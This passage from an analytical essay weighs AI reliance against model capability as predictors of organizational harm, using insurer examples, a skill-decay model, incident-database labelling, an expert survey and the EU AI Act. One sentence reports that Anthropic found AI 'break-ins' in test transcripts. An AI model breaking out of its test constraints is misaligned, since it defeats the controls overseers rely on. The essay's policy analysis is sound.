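Suppose insurers' models get between 2% and 3% of claims wrong, decision shares range from 10% to 90%, and staff miss between 20% and 80% of the AI's errors. Differences in model quality could then give one insurer up to 1.5 times as many undetected AI errors as another, while differences in decision share and checking could give it up to 36 times as many.

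Those ranges are invented, because nobody has published decision shares and catch rates for a sample of comparable firms. Some evidence suggests that leading models are similar in capability. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) divides models' scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, average 0.94, and GPT-4.1, from 2025, averages 0.96.

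Small gaps near the top of a test can matter, though. A model that is right 99% of the time makes half as many mistakes as one that is right 98% of the time. Park and colleagues also cap each ratio at 1, so their scale can't show any improvement beyond the human level. And some organizations use cheap or old models instead of leading ones, while others, like the agencies in Australia and Michigan, use software that hardly counts as a model.

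How much capability varies also depends on the period studied. Most insurers may have similar models in a single year, but the models of 2026 are far better than those of 2023. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57 on the scale just described. A researcher comparing 300 insurers in one month would find little variation in capability, while one following a single insurer for three years would find a large change. The third step is therefore much more plausible when comparing insurers at one time than when following one insurer over several years.

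### The enrichment paradox

Organizations hand over more work to systems that do it well, so capability may be one of the causes of reliance. If so, the two are not rival explanations of harm. In March 2026, Park and colleagues published a mathematical model of this process. Its variables are people's unaided skill, H, and the share of work they delegate to AI, D. The AI's capability, K, is fixed. All three range from 0 to 1.

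Skill changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part describes learning, which comes only from the work people still do themselves, 1 − D, and slows as they approach full skill. Learning is also very slow when people have almost no skill to build on, although a small constant, ε, keeps the rate above zero. The second part describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

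Delegation changes at the rate

γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K > H) and when those around them delegate. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two influences.

How much skill people keep depends heavily on how fast they learn relative to how fast they forget. If the two rates, α and β, are equal and people always delegate a fifth of their work, their skill settles at about 75% of the maximum. If they delegate half, it settles at about 10%. But if people learn five times as fast as they forget, they can delegate half their work and keep about 80% of their skill.

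In the full model, people's declining skill makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more and lose more skill. For any K below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. Depending on where they start, people end up either delegating nothing and keeping all their skill, or delegating everything and keeping none.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with some random variation and an AI that was unavailable 5% of the time. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and to 0.16 at K = 0.90. They call this the enrichment paradox, after a finding in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilize a population of predators and prey. Their proposed remedies follow from the equations. At K = 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. In a similar simulation, final skill was 0.35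 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.13 when it was always available.

The threshold near 0.85 comes from the equations, and nobody has observed it. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the threshold as a hypothesis. They place GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, which would mean that most professions have been using AI above the threshold for more than three years. Studies of doctors and programmers since then have found modest losses, no change or some gains. They have not found a collapse, though one could still happen.

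The evidence for the equations is also weaker than it looks. To estimate how fast people forget, Park and colleagues took one observed decline in each of four fields and chose the value of β that reproduced it. Since this procedure always produces a match, the match doesn't test the equations. For medicine, they used the Polish colonoscopy result, which they treat as lost skill, although lower effort explains it better. For aviation, they treated a 38% failure rate among pilots on a test as a 38% loss of skill.

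The paper's main test compares the model with mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and the fit is close. But the test uses each country's internet adoption as its level of delegation instead of letting the model predict it. It therefore tests only the equation for skill, not the one in which capability drives delegation, which is the equation that matters for comparing the two proxies.

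The evidence cited for that link includes a rise from 30% to 34% over six months in the share of GitHub Copilot's suggestions that programmers accepted. Programmers getting used to the tool could also have caused that rise. Reliance also depends on factors other than capability. The Australian government relied on Robodebt despite its crude arithmetic, and the Chinese medical-device company raised AI use from a low base by threatening to fine people.

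Still, capability probably affects reliance. Even if that effect is large, measures of reliance should predict harm better than measures of capability, provided that capability does most of its harm by leading organizations to rely on AI. Similarly, rain makes roads wet and wet roads make cars skid, but a sensor in the road would predict skids better than a rain gauge in the next town because it measures something closer to the accident.

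The equations support the third step in one respect. When K is below 1, one firm can end up fully skilled and another helpless, even with the same AI. As K approaches 1, though, nearly every firm ends up dependent. Reliance would then vary little between firms, and differences in model quality would explain more of the remaining differences in harm.

Capability would also be the better early warning. A regulator who notices that models have become good at a new type of claim can ask an insurer about its staffing plans before it dismisses its assessors, whereas one who measures only this year's reliance will learn of the dismissals afterwards.

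### What incident counts leave out

Earlier sections described how to measure decision share, catch rates and fallback capacity, so the fourth step is sound, though expensive. Whether the results predict harm is a separate question. The AI Incident Database is the closest thing to a general record of harm, and Ibrahim and colleagues labelled 147 of its 1,339 entries, or 11%, as over-reliance.

The labelling instructions ruled out scams, fraud and other malicious use, as well as technical failures with no human element, so many of the entries outside the 11% are of kinds that neither proxy was meant to explain. The figure therefore does not show that reliance explains 11% of the harm and capability the rest.

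The count of 147 is also uncertain. An entry counted only if all three language models agreed on it. When one of the researchers labelled 100 entries without seeing the models' answers, their labels matched on 78. The researcher and the models each found 37 cases of over-reliance but agreed on only 26. If those error rates applied to the whole database, about 44 of the 147 labels would be wrong and about 208 cases would be missing, so the true total would be a little over 300. Even that correction is doubtful, because the paper says the sample contained 50 entries the models had labelled as over-reliance, which doesn't match the 37 in its results. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

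Better labels would not solve the main problem, which is that the database has no denominators. Suppose it held 100 incidents from a single industry of 7,000 organizations. Here are two ways of dividing them:

| Organizations | Incidents | Number of organizations | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely heavily on AI | 60 | 6,000 | 1.0% |
| Rely lightly on AI | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Use a strong model | 70 | 5,000 | 1.4% |
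| Use a weak model | 30 | 2,000 | 1.5% |

Judged by incident rates, reliance separates safe organizations from unsafe ones much better than capability does, but the heavy users are the safe ones. The incident counts alone make both heavy reliance and strong models look dangerous. If 1,000 organizations relied heavily on AI and 6,000 lightly, the same 60 incidents among heavy users and 40 among light users would make heavy reliance look about nine times as dangerous. The real database contains only incident counts, the equivalent of the second column.

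Another difficulty is that people can label an incident as over-reliance only after the AI has made a mistake. The label partly describes the outcome, so it can't be used to predict it. A decision share recorded at the start of the year doesn't have this problem.

No one knows how many incidents go unnoticed, either. Few companies search for them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of its four break-ins. It discovered the fourth later, in transcripts the search had missed.

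A regulator with 300 insurers could test whether reliance predicts harm better than capability does. In January it would record each insurer's decision share, catch rate and fallback capacity, and test each insurer's model on the same set of old claims. Over the following year, independent assessors would check a random sample of settlements, including those made by people, and the regulator would count the late ones. It could then compare every pair of insurers to see how often each measure correctly predicted which one did more harm. A measure with no predictive value would be right about half the time.

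The test would have to count ordinary mistakes as well as scandals. If one insurer in a hundred has a scandal each year, 300 insurers would produce about three a year, far too few to compare. The regulator should also test a combination of reliance, model error and human error, since the example of the two insurers suggests that it would predict harm better than reliance or capability alone. Nobody appears to have run a test like this in any industry.

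### What experts fear

Without such data, people use expert opinion, and experts link the worst outcomes more to capability than to reliance. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 types of risk in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see others' answers and may revise their own. Dangerous capabilities ranked first for expected severity over five years, and over-reliance and unsafe use ranked 20th. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if organizations and governments took no further measures against AI risks.

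Over-reliance ranked much higher, at eighth, when the experts named the three risks that most worried them. The difference may partly reflect who answered, since every expert chose three top concerns but rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. The severity scale may also have contributed. "Catastrophic" meant roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and it is easier to imagine a weapon causing that much harm than 50,000 offices causing it through slightly worse decisions.

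The ranking compares types of risk worldwide, so it doesn't contradict the claim that reliance explains why one insurer does more harm than another. It is also based on opinions, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

Reliance was also part of the study's definition of vulnerability, which included how far a group's or industry's people and operations interact with AI or depend on it. The experts used this definition to rate how vulnerable different groups and industries were to each risk, so an industry's dependence on AI could count towards its vulnerability to fraud or system failure as well as to over-reliance. They judged the health sector highly vulnerable to over-reliance, but considered the information, finance and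 national security sectors the most vulnerable overall.

### Both proxies in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI models by capability and their uses by something closer to reliance. The developer of a general-purpose model has extra duties if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training compute is easy to calculate but is only a proxy for capability, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute.

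The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark results, autonomy and reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This measures use rather than reliance, since a firm that only uses the model to polish letters still counts.

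The Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. When the Commission considers adding a use to the list, it must look at how widely organizations use the system or are likely to, how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. It must also consider how far the people affected depend on the outcome, particularly if they can't reasonably opt out, and how easily the outcome could be corrected or reversed. Training compute is not among these criteria. The Act doesn't weight the criteria, so the Commission has to judge how much each one matters.

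In the criteria, "depend" has a different meaning from the one used for organizations. Someone who needs unemployment benefit can't opt out of the agency's decision, even if the agency could go back to paper files tomorrow. A marketing department, on the other hand, might be unable to work without its AI while nobody outside the company depends on what it produces. The criteria protect the benefit claimant, but they don't cover whether the agency could keep paying people during an outage.

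Robodebt would have done badly on nearly all of these criteria. Its victims could not opt out, it acted with little human involvement, and it took years to reverse. But it might have fallen outside the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Reliance on a system matters under the Act only if the system has some minimum capability.
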